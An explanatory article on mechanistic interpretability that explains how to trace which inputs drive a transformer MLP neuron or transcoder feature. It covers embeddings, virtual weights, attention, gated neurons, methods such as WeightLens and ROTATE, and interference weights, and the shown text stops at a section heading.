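# Explaining what a transformer neuron responds to by tracing its inputs through weights and attention

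## What is a neuron in a transformer, and where do its inputs come from?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every position, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The network is a stack of layers, each made of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which most papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block moves information between positions, and the MLP then processes the vector at each position separately. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP. Its value is a single number that the network computes at every token, high for some inputs and low for others.

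Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained network performs, want to know what inputs a given neuron responds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An account of a model that omits its neurons therefore misses most of the model. One approach is to run the model on a large body of text and record when the neuron's activation is high. Another is to work backwards from the neuron, through the weights and attention, to the tokens that drove it. This is feasible because most of the steps between a token and a neuron are additions and matrix multiplications, and the exceptions occur in known places.

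### From the embedding to the neuron

At each position t in a text, the model first looks up the embedding of the token there, a learned vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, adds a second learned vector that encodes the position. Models with rotary attention instead encode position when attention compares two tokens.

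That vector is the start of the residual stream at position t. Every later block computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks below it. Later blocks can cancel what earlier ones added. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and suggested that these neurons free up room in the stream by deleting information.

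Before each block, the model normalises the stream. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that everything except the division is linear up to an added constant, so an analyst can fold it into the weight matrix that follows. The divisor, however, depends on the whole stream at that position, so a large contribution unrelated to a neuron will shrink all the contributions that affect it.

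Write n(t) for the normalised stream that the MLP receives at position t. A neuron with input weights w and bias b then computes

```
pre-activation:   p = w · n(t) + b
activation:       a = g(p)
```

The dot product is large when n(t) points in the same direction as w. Llama and several other recent families omit the bias. The function g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or the smoother GELU. The neuron's output weights form a fixed vector, which the model scales by a and adds to the stream.

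Although a dot product can be taken with any direction in the hidden layer, neurons have a special status because g acts on each one separately. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard argument. Without g, one could rotate the hidden layer by any angle and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the network's output. With g, such a rotation does change the output. Interpretability researchers call a set of axes that the architecture marks out in this way a privileged basis. It makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it. The residual stream has no privileged basis.

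The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that recent experiments use have a more complicated neuron. Their MLPs are gated: each neuron has two input vectors, a "gate" and an "up" vector, and its activation is

```
a = g(w_gate · n(t)) × (w_up · n(t))
```

A gated neuron therefore has two pre-activations to explain, and it multiplies them after applying g to the gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that this simplifies at high activations. When the gate pre-activation is large and positive, g hardly changes it, so the neuron's activation is close to a product of two dot products. That product is strongly positive when the residual stream aligns with the sum of the gate and up vectors, and strongly negative when it aligns with the gate vector minus the up vector. The paper therefore treats each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign, each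 with a single effective input direction. The approximation does not hold at low activations.

### What an attention head adds

The vector n(t) would depend on the current token alone if it were not for attention. Each attention block contains several heads that operate in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. A head's work at position t splits into choosing how much to take from each position s (from the start of the text up to t itself) and determining what to take from it:

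```
score(t,s) = n(t)ᵀ W_QK n(s) / √d
A(t,s)     = exp(score(t,s)) / Σ_r exp(score(t,r))
head(t)    = Σ_s A(t,s) · W_OV n(s)
```

Here n(t) and n(s) are the normalised streams that the attention block receives, the sum over r runs over the same positions as s, and d is the head's internal dimension, often 64 or 128. The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query-side vector n(t) when the key-side vector n(s) is held fixed, and vice versa. The second line is the softmax, which turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one. Because of this fixed sum, a position can lose attention when another position's score rises, even if its own score stays the same.

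Elhage and colleagues call the two halves of an attention head the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit, W_QK, combines the head's query and key weights and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_OV, combines its value and output weights and determines what the head copies. For a fixed attention pattern, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors at the source positions, so many tracing methods record the pattern on one text and treat it as a constant, an approach called frozen attention.

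A(t,s) is the weight that the head gives to the vector at position s. In the first layer, that vector is only the embedding of the token at s, so A(t,s) is also the weight given to that token. In higher layers, the vector also contains whatever earlier heads and neurons have added, including information about other tokens, so what the head moves to t may have little to do with the token at s.

### The routes into a neuron

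Since the stream is a sum and a dot product distributes over sums, the pre-activation is a sum too. With biases left out and the gain and centring of the normalisation folded into w, a neuron that is not gated has

```
p = (1/scale) × [  w · e(t)
                 + Σ_k a_k(t) (w · v_k)
                 + Σ_h Σ_s A_h(t,s) (w · W_OV,h n_h(s))  ]
```

The scale is the divisor from the normalisation, and e(t) is the embedding with any position vector. The index k runs over the neurons in earlier layers, v_k is the output weights of neuron k, and h runs over the heads up to and including the neuron's own layer. Elhage and colleagues derived this form without normalisation for a single-layer model, where the middle line is empty. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) keeps the scale in its expression for one head's contribution to a first-layer neuron of GPT-2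 Small.

The top line is the contribution from the current token and its position. Apart from its scale, this contribution does not depend on the surrounding tokens.

The middle line gives the contributions of neurons in earlier layers at the same position. Each neuron contributes its activation on this text times a virtual weight, w · v_k, a fixed number that one can compute without running the model. These contributions can depend on other tokens as well as the current one, because a neuron may have fired in response to information that an attention head moved to position t.

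Part of a neuron's input is information that attention has moved in. Neuron 704 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which Gibson found, illustrates how much can arrive this way. He fixed the current token as "the", which carries no information about British or American spelling, and calculated how each token elsewhere in the text would push the neuron through a group of six heads. "Colour", "Labour" and "Scotland" push it in one direction, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other. A head can also attend to its own position, in which case the current token reaches the neuron both directly and through the OV circuit.

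Any of these terms can be negative, and the neuron responds only to the total. A token that contributes +2 will not make a neuron fire if an earlier neuron contributes −3 and nothing else makes up the difference.

### Features and transcoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Much of the recent work on tracing inputs therefore replaces raw neurons with features, which are easier to name. A feature is a direction that an auxiliary model has learned and that is meant to represent one concept.

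The auxiliary model that matters most here is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed into a tool for tracing. It is a wider substitute for one MLP. It receives the same input x and learns to produce the same output:

```
z      = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
output = W_dec z + b_dec
loss   = |MLP(x) − output|² + λ Σ_i |z_i|
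```

The last term of the loss penalises activity, so that only a few of the many hidden units, called features, are active at any token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which sets how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

A feature's encoder vector does the same job as a neuron's input weights. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that a transcoder has the same structure as an MLP, two fully connected blocks with an activation function between them, but adds a sparsity constraint. Any method that splits "encoder vector · stream" into contributions will therefore split "input weights · stream" in the same way. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build their method on a variant of transcoders, but say that one can use MLP neurons instead and keep the later steps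 unchanged.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the gated neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. It tests subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely when every other neuron was held at its average value. Circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, an older kind of auxiliary model that reconstructs activations instead of imitating a layer, needed a similar number of features. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself. A transcoder only approximates the MLP, so a trace through it inherits the error.

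The same arithmetic applies to neurons and transcoder features, but findings about one may not hold for the other. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 publicly available transcoders with the MLPs they were trained to imitate and found that many features are close copies of single neurons, with both encoder and decoder pointing in nearly the same directions as the neuron's own weights. In late layers these copies account for more than half of all feature activations, although they are a minority of the features. They are much rarer in early layers. Even close copies respond more narrowly than the original neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical copy fires about a third as often as its neuron, so a correct description of the feature would miss most of the occasions on which the neuron fires. Other features have no matching neuron. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases that Shabalin and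 Piotrowski tried, the best-matching feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most, while for neurons in the same test the figure was close to zero.

### What "typical input" can mean

"The inputs that typically drive this neuron" can mean the tokens or earlier components that raise the pre-activation when present, which are the positive terms in the sum above. It can also mean the texts on which the neuron actually fires. These can differ. A token may have a large positive term but rarely occur, or it may raise the pre-activation only through a head that in practice never attends to it. A neuron may also fire often on "the" even though the word itself contributes almost nothing to the pre-activation.

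A single trace also doesn't show what is typical. Dunefsky and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an analyst finds that a feature for Polish surnames caused a later feature to activate on one text. The trace of that text doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames might have the same effect on other texts, or whether the Polish feature might be on while the later one stays off.

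Both readings also assume some distribution of texts. A neuron that seems to fire only on French in a mostly English corpus may turn out to respond to several languages in a broader one. Token contributions depend on the distribution too. The direct term for a token may be fixed, but how often it applies depends on how common the token is. A contribution through attention depends on everything else in the text, because the softmax divides by a sum over all positions. Gibson measured that sum for heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. It was fairly stable within one text, but in one of the heads it settled at a clearly different level for a Java program than for the other texts, so the same token would receive a different share of attention in code.

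It also matters how much of a neuron's activation range one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored neurons and transcoder features by how distinguishable the texts that activate them are from other texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from their highest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range.

For some years, the standard way to describe a neuron was to look only at its strongest activations. Bills and colleagues set the pattern in 2023. They ran a large dataset through the model, collected the passages that activated each neuron most, and gave these to a larger language model, with the activation at every token marked, to write a description. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that the marks show where a unit fired but often not which tokens made it fire, and that the resulting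 descriptions can be as empty as "variety of words on variety of topics". One of their examples is a transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on references to entities the text has already mentioned. In a list of its top passages, the later reference is marked but the earlier mention is not. Finding the earlier mention requires following the attention heads back from the reference.

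## What can be read from a neuron's input weights alone?

A model's weights are enough to compute part of a neuron's input without running the model on any text. They give the current token's contribution, w · e(t), and the virtual weights from earlier neurons, w · v_k, which together make up the direct path. Methods that use only the weights usually leave out attention, because where a head attends depends on the text.

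### From tokens to neurons

For a neuron in the first layer, one folds the gain and centring of the normalisation into the input weights w, takes the dot product of w with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), and sorts the results. Tokens at the top of the list raise the pre-activation most when they are the current token, and tokens at the bottom lower it most. The list doesn't show whether the neuron fires, because that also depends on the bias, the normalisation's divisor and the output of the first attention block. The list also favours tokens with long embedding vectors, which have large dot products but also increase the divisor, so part of their apparent advantage disappears when the model runs.

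For a neuron in a later layer, the embedding may be only a small part of the stream. The dot product of the embedding with the neuron's input weights is still a valid term in the sum, but one also needs the virtual weights, one for each earlier neuron. If a virtual weight is large and positive, the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's input when it fires. Relating this effect to tokens requires knowing which tokens make the earlier neuron fire, so the analysis starts at the first layer and works upwards.

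This example uses invented numbers and a model with a three-dimensional residual stream, ReLU neurons with no bias, a scale of 1 and no attention. A first-layer neuron has input weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and output weights v = (0.2, 0, 1.5). A later neuron has input weights u = (0, 1, 2), so the virtual weight between them is u · v = 3.0.

| Current token | Embedding e | First neuron, w · e | Later neuron, u · e only | Later neuron, both terms |
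|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1.0, 0.2, 0.4) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 2.0 × 3.0 = 7.0 |
| puppy | (0.8, −0.1, 0.4) | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 1.9 × 3.0 = 6.4 |
| the | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| tax | (−0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The later neuron appears to respond equally to "dog" and "tax" based on the embeddings alone. The virtual weight shows that it is a dog neuron, because "dog" and "puppy" reach it through the first neuron and "tax" does not.

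### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Researchers often skip the earlier neurons and compare a later neuron's weights with the vocabulary directly. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, gave an argument for doing this with every weight in GPT-2, including the input weights of neurons, which they call keys. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary token, and let E′ be a matrix that undoes it, so that E E′ is the identity. For a stream vector x and input weights w,

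```
x · w  =  (x E) · (E′ w)
```

The first factor expresses the stream as one score per vocabulary token, and the second expresses the neuron's weights in the same form. If the stream is meaningful as token scores, the neuron's weights should be too. In practice, Dar and colleagues replace E′ with the transpose of E, which they found works better when a reader looks only at the few highest-scoring tokens. The two would be nearly proportional for a large random matrix, but trained embeddings are not random in this way. With the transpose, the calculation is the same as the token ranking above. For a first-layer neuron, it gives the exact direct contribution of each token. For a later neuron, it depends on the assumption that the stream can still be read as token scores at that depth.

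Dar and colleagues left out the normalisation and the biases. Their evidence from GPT-2 Medium supports the approach only in part. In about 5% of neurons, the top 100 tokens for the input weights and the top 100 for the output weights had at least 15 in common, and these neurons' lists often had a recognisable topic, such as months or bodily organs. When they ran the model on 60 film reviews, the top tokens for the most active neurons' weights matched those for the residual stream at the same point better than those for a randomly chosen stream vector. Neither test checked whether feeding the listed tokens to the model made the neuron fire. Dar and colleagues also acknowledged that reading weights as vocabulary does not rule out other factors.

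The calculation takes little compute to repeat on newer models, and the results are just as uneven. In the fourteenth of the sixteen layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the output weights of a few neurons give lists of closely related tokens, such as variants of "coming" or of "det". Many others give unrelated word fragments. Neurons whose output weights match the vocabulary well are more common in the later layers, but this reveals little about what the same neurons' input weights detect.

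Another complication is that a model uses its vocabulary twice: an embedding matrix represents the tokens it takes in, and an unembedding matrix turns the final stream into scores for the next token. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use one matrix for both, but Llama 3.1 8B has separate ones. A match with the embedding matrix suggests that the neuron responds to the current token, while a match with the unembedding matrix suggests that it responds to a prediction the earlier layers have already begun to form. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron that responds to such a prediction in layer 28 of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its weights match "review", and it fires most strongly where a review is about to begin, for example on the line break after the description of an e-book. The word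 need not have appeared yet, so a reader who took the list of matches to be about input tokens would wrongly expect the neuron to respond to the word itself.

### Gated neurons have two input vectors

Each gated neuron in OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Qwen has two token lists, one for its gate vector and one for its up vector. Whether a token is at the top or the bottom of the up list matters only in combination with the output weights, because flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves what the neuron adds to the residual stream unchanged.

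Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine similarity between each pair of a neuron's three vectors (gate, up and output) in 12 models from the Gemma 2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, their representative case, the gate and up vectors of most neurons are close to orthogonal, so one list is not enough to cover both input vectors.

A neuron's gate and up vectors can be orthogonal and still respond to the same concept. If the gate vector is (1, 0), the up vector is (0, 1) and the concept lies in the direction (1, 1), the two vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with the concept. A neuron with a single input direction would have a positive pre-activation on half of all possible inputs. A neuron that needs both dot products to be positive is limited to the smaller region where two such halves overlap. Gerstner and Schütze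 call this double checking, and they found it in an OLMo neuron that promotes "well" and fires most strongly on the "Oh" of "Oh, well".

The output weights can also provide a clue to what a neuron reads. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up and output vectors is positive in the early to middle layers and negative at the end. Neurons with a positive cosine tend to add more of what they detect, and those with a negative cosine tend to remove it. An output vector with a clear token list may therefore indicate the input too. In Llama 3.2 3B, the output vector matches at least one of the input vectors, with an absolute cosine above 0.5, in a quarter of all neurons and in up to half of those in layers 7 to 11. In more than 80% of these matching neurons, the output vector resembles the up vector but not the gate vector, so it gives no information about the gate. Even in matching neurons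 the cosine is usually well below 1, and such a neuron may write something related to what it reads, such as "Dublin" after detecting "Ireland". In GPT-2, which has no gates, the neurons that remove what they detect are by contrast mostly in earlier layers.

Neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo 7B shows that weights can mislead. Its output vector points towards "again", and both input vectors point away from it. These weights don't settle whether the neuron fires when "again" is a likely or unlikely next word, but they do suggest that the gate and up pre-activations should usually have the same sign. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) checked this on 45,734 texts, about 20 million tokens, and recorded the strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations. The two pre-activations often had opposite signs. Three of the combinations showed either no pattern or one with no obvious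 link to "again". The fourth, in which both were negative, had much smaller activations, but the largest occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, for example after "once".

Swish, OLMo's nonlinearity, returns a slightly negative number when the gate value is slightly negative. Multiplying that number by a negative up value gives a small positive activation, which strengthens "again" a little. An analyst who treats a negative gate value as "off", as one could with ReLU, would miss the only behaviour of this neuron that Gerstner and Schütze found easy to interpret.

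### Splitting one weight vector into several directions

Even if we ignore gating, a neuron that responds to several concepts has input weights that blend them, so a single list of the tokens that best match those weights may represent none of the concepts well. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate the concepts with a method called ROTATE. It works on raw neurons, which is useful because Arora and colleagues could describe a circuit about as compactly with neurons as with learned features.

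ROTATE uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. A direction that matches a handful of tokens strongly and ignores the others has high kurtosis across the vocabulary. The authors first checked that this goes with coherent meaning. Earlier research had identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B whose output weights represent a single concept. The median neuron of this kind ranked at the 90th and 95th percentile for kurtosis, respectively, compared with random neurons from the same layers. The method then looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but stays close to the neuron's own weights w, by minimising

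```
loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)
```

After each search, the method masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. It also masks "glitch tokens", rarely trained tokens with extreme embeddings that would otherwise steer the search toward them. Each resulting vector is called a vocabulary channel.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of gate vectors from 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the matching texts.

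| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Best alternative, using features of sparse autoencoders | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |

On Gemma, taking the top tokens of a neuron's weights, masking them and taking the next ones did no better than chance. This is strong evidence against relying on a simple token list for a typical neuron in a recent model, although such lists work for the minority of neurons with one clear concept.

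In another experiment, removing one channel at a time from the weights made the neuron's activation fall towards zero on the texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on the others. This follows partly from the setup, because each text was assigned to the channel that had the largest dot product with its stream vector, and removing that channel subtracts an amount proportional to this dot product. The size of the drop is still informative, because the neuron would have kept most of its activation on a text that drove it mainly through other directions.

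ROTATE describes whole neurons by combining the channels of their gate and up vectors. On 150 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model judge preferred these descriptions to those from a strong pipeline based on activating texts in 63–69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Against a simpler baseline that combined top-activating texts with a plain token list, ROTATE's descriptions roughly tied on the 100 strongest texts and did better on lower-ranked ones. The descriptions depend on text as well as weights. The search for channels uses no text, but the model that described each channel was also shown the texts that activated it most, from a sample of 2 million tokens.

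### WeightLens

ROTATE analyzes one weight vector at a time, without tracing which earlier neurons feed it. WeightLens traces inputs through earlier layers, as in the example with "dog" and "tax". It works on transcoder features, where the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced WeightLens in 2025 and applied it to transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

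Most virtual weights are noise, so the method assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. It measures this with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the mean. It processes the layers in order, from first to last:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by all token embeddings and keeps the outliers as candidate tokens. The threshold is a z-score of 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma and Llama.
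2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers and keeps those with a z-score above 3. The feature inherits the token descriptions of these earlier features as further candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards the tokens that don't activate the feature.

The description is the list of surviving tokens, with inflected forms such as "prepare" and "preparing" merged. Producing it requires no text corpus or explainer model. The description can also include tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but the method has no way to check these.

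A feature in layer 20 of Gemma that fires on variants of "all" shows why the second step matters. The tokens whose embeddings best match its encoder are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are the ends of proper names and do not activate it. But its strongest virtual weight comes from a layer-18 feature whose own embedding list is "All", "all" and "ALL". In a trace of the layer-20 feature on the prompt "The team completed all", with attention frozen, the layer-18 feature contributed 8.03 and the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91. The embedding's contribution seems at odds with the layer-20 feature's embedding list, but this may be because the trace also counted routes from the embedding through attention heads, which the list leaves out.

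The third step is meant to find tokens that activate the feature in any context, but it tests only whether a token activates the feature with no context. A token that passes might still fail to activate the feature in a sentence where attention brings in something that suppresses it. The test also does not isolate the direct path, because the attention heads still run, although they can attend only to the token itself and to any start-of-text marker.

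Validation removes bad connections. For example, a layer-21 feature that fires on insects living on plants, especially larvae, has a strong virtual weight from a feature for frequently asked questions. This is an interference weight, and validation filters out the tokens that come with it. Without validation, wrong tokens would also pass from one layer's descriptions to the next and accumulate.

Validation can also remove good candidates. A layer-3 feature fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word alone activates the layer-3 feature, so the method drops both. The token "receptor" passes validation and appears in many of the texts that strongly activate the feature, but it accounts for only part of what the feature responds to.

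Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions on about 250 features per layer in ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. They compared these descriptions with ones from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, and from MaxAct*, which gives an explainer model 15 texts sampled from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that fit the description activate the feature more strongly than other texts do. Purity measures whether the feature stays inactive on texts that don't fit the description. Each score has a maximum of 1.

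| Measure | Method | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 18 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | WeightLens | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| | Neuronpedia | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Responsiveness | WeightLens | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | Neuronpedia | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
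| Purity | WeightLens | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| | Neuronpedia | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity of the three methods in all ten layers tested. Its responsiveness was equal to or slightly below that of the other methods up to layer 10, and higher from layer 12 on. This is what one would expect from a method that lists tokens known to activate the feature but misses many of its other triggers. A fourth measure, which tests whether changing the feature alters the model's output as the description implies, was close to zero for every method in most layers.

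The method also leaves many features without a description. It kept at least one token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Most of the others depend on context. Neuronpedia's descriptions of these features also scored poorly, so the favourable comparison on clarity applies to features that were easier to describe. Because later features receive tokens from earlier ones, a feature without a description also contributes no tokens to later features.

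In Gemma and Llama, the features that WeightLens can describe are most common in the early layers. They are scarce in the middle layers and become somewhat more common again towards the end, where some link a token to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". GPT-2 has no such dip in the middle layers. The authors suggest that rotary attention, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 does not, may cause the dip, but they did not test this. Layer 12 of Gemma had few features with a validated token, although only about six features are active there at a time. Most features in that layer respond to a very specific pattern in the surrounding text.

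Golimblevskaia and colleagues concede that WeightLens does not capture such features well, and their companion method, CircuitLens, analyzes them by running the model on text. They also describe WeightLens as specific to transcoders and report no results for raw neurons. The arithmetic would be the same for raw neurons, but plain token lists scored at chance on Gemma's neurons, which is a reason to doubt that WeightLens would work as well on them.

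## Does a large weight show that an input matters?

A large virtual weight can be meaningless, like the one that links the feature for frequently asked questions to the larvae feature. These are called interference weights, and they arise because a model has to fit more directions into its residual stream than the stream has dimensions.

### Why unrelated components share large weights

In a plane, two directions can be at right angles, so that a neuron reading one of them picks up nothing of the other. A third direction has to overlap with at least one of the two. Suppose a model stores three features in a two-dimensional residual stream, evenly spaced:

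```
f1 = ( 1.0,  0.00)
f2 = (−0.5,  0.87)
f3 = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

Three later ReLU neurons without biases each have the job of detecting one feature, and each has that feature's direction as its input weights. The virtual weights are the dot products:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| f2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| f3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

When only f1 is active, with an activation of 1, neuron 1 receives 1.0 and the other two receive −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. The result is correct, and the −0.5 weights don't affect it, although they are half as large in magnitude as the 1.0 weights. When f1 and f2 are active together, the −0.5 weights reduce the input to neurons 1 and 2 to 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 each, half of what it should be. If the two features never occur together in the training text, these weights cause no errors for training to correct.

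Interference can also be positive. With five evenly spaced directions in the same plane, neighbours have a dot product of about 0.31, and each neuron needs a bias of about −0.31 to stay off when only a neighbouring feature is active. A positive weight therefore connects a feature and a neuron that are never active together, and an analyst could easily mistake the feature for a real input.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to do this kind of compression. One network had to recover 100 features compressed into 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. A second network had to reproduce a more complex circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its useful weights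 and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

In a large model, some interference weights will also be large because there are so many of them. If they followed a normal distribution, about 1 in 740 would have a z-score above 3, the threshold WeightLens uses for connections between features. A feature that receives connections from 100,000 features in earlier layers would then have about 135 that pass the threshold by chance.

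### Corrections that use activation statistics

One remedy is to check which components are active at the same time. In the part of *Circuit Tracing* on what they call global weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic collected from a corpus. Let V be the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature, let a_s and a_t be their activations, and let E be the average over all token positions in the corpus. The two corrected scores, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), are

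```
ERA   = V × E[ a_s · 1(a_t > 0) ]
TWERA = V × E[ a_s · a_t ] / E[ a_t ]
```

The term 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. Dunefsky and colleagues derived the source's direct contribution for transcoders. ERA averages this contribution over the corpus, counting it as zero where the target is inactive. TWERA averages it only over positions where the target is active, with more weight on strong activations because weak ones often have mixed meanings. TWERA also divides by E[a_t], but this doesn't change the order of a single target's inputs, so ERA and TWERA rank them differently only because TWERA gives strong activations more weight.

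This invented example shows where the scores are right and where they are wrong. A target with a ReLU and a bias of −0.5 has an activation of 2 at 10 of 1,000 positions and 0 at the others. Four of its sources are listed below, and other inputs make up the rest of its activation.

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Activation 1 at eight of the target's ten positions | 0.004 | 0.4 |
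| B | 3.0 | Activation 1 at 50 positions where the target is off | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | Activation 10 at all 1,000 positions | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| D | −4.0 | Activation 1 at the same 50 positions as B | 0 | 0 |

B correctly gets zero on both scores because, despite its large weight, it is never active with the target. C ranks first on both, although it contributes the same 0.5 everywhere and so doesn't help explain when the target fires. Neither score compares the positions where the target is on with those where it is off. D also gets zero, yet without D to cancel B, the target would fire at 50 more positions.

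Ameisen and colleagues report similar strengths and weaknesses in a real model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of several MLP layers, on an 18-layer transformer. The virtual weight between two of its features therefore uses the sum of the source's decoders for the layers in between. One feature promotes the names of games, and many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. Many more of the top connections made sense when ranked by TWERA. Another feature for game names and one for ultimate frisbee ranked high on both lists. But many connections with extremely small virtual weights also got high TWERA scores, so TWERA does more than filter out interference. Ameisen and colleagues also say TWERA handles inhibition badly.

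Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that TWERA is less reliable as a weight-based method because it depends on the corpus and can differ widely from the original weights. This objection matters if the aim is to describe the connection itself. A neuron's typical inputs, however, unavoidably depend to some extent on the corpus, so an analyst looking for them should name the corpus used.

Both scores cover only the direct path, so they leave out what attention brings from other positions and any routes through intermediate features. The formulas also assume that activations are often exactly zero. This is true of raw ReLU neurons, but a gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. To apply the scores to gated neurons, an analyst would have to set a threshold for "active" and score positive and negative activations separately.

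Ameisen and colleagues also restricted the analysis to a narrow set of texts. They ran the 18-layer model on all 10,000 prompts asking for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the 2,931 features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without any correction. For example, features for one operand fed into features for particular combinations of digits, which fed into features for the sum. Restricting the prompts removes connections to features that play no part in addition, but the remaining inputs describe only a feature's role in addition.

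### Measuring every weight in a small model

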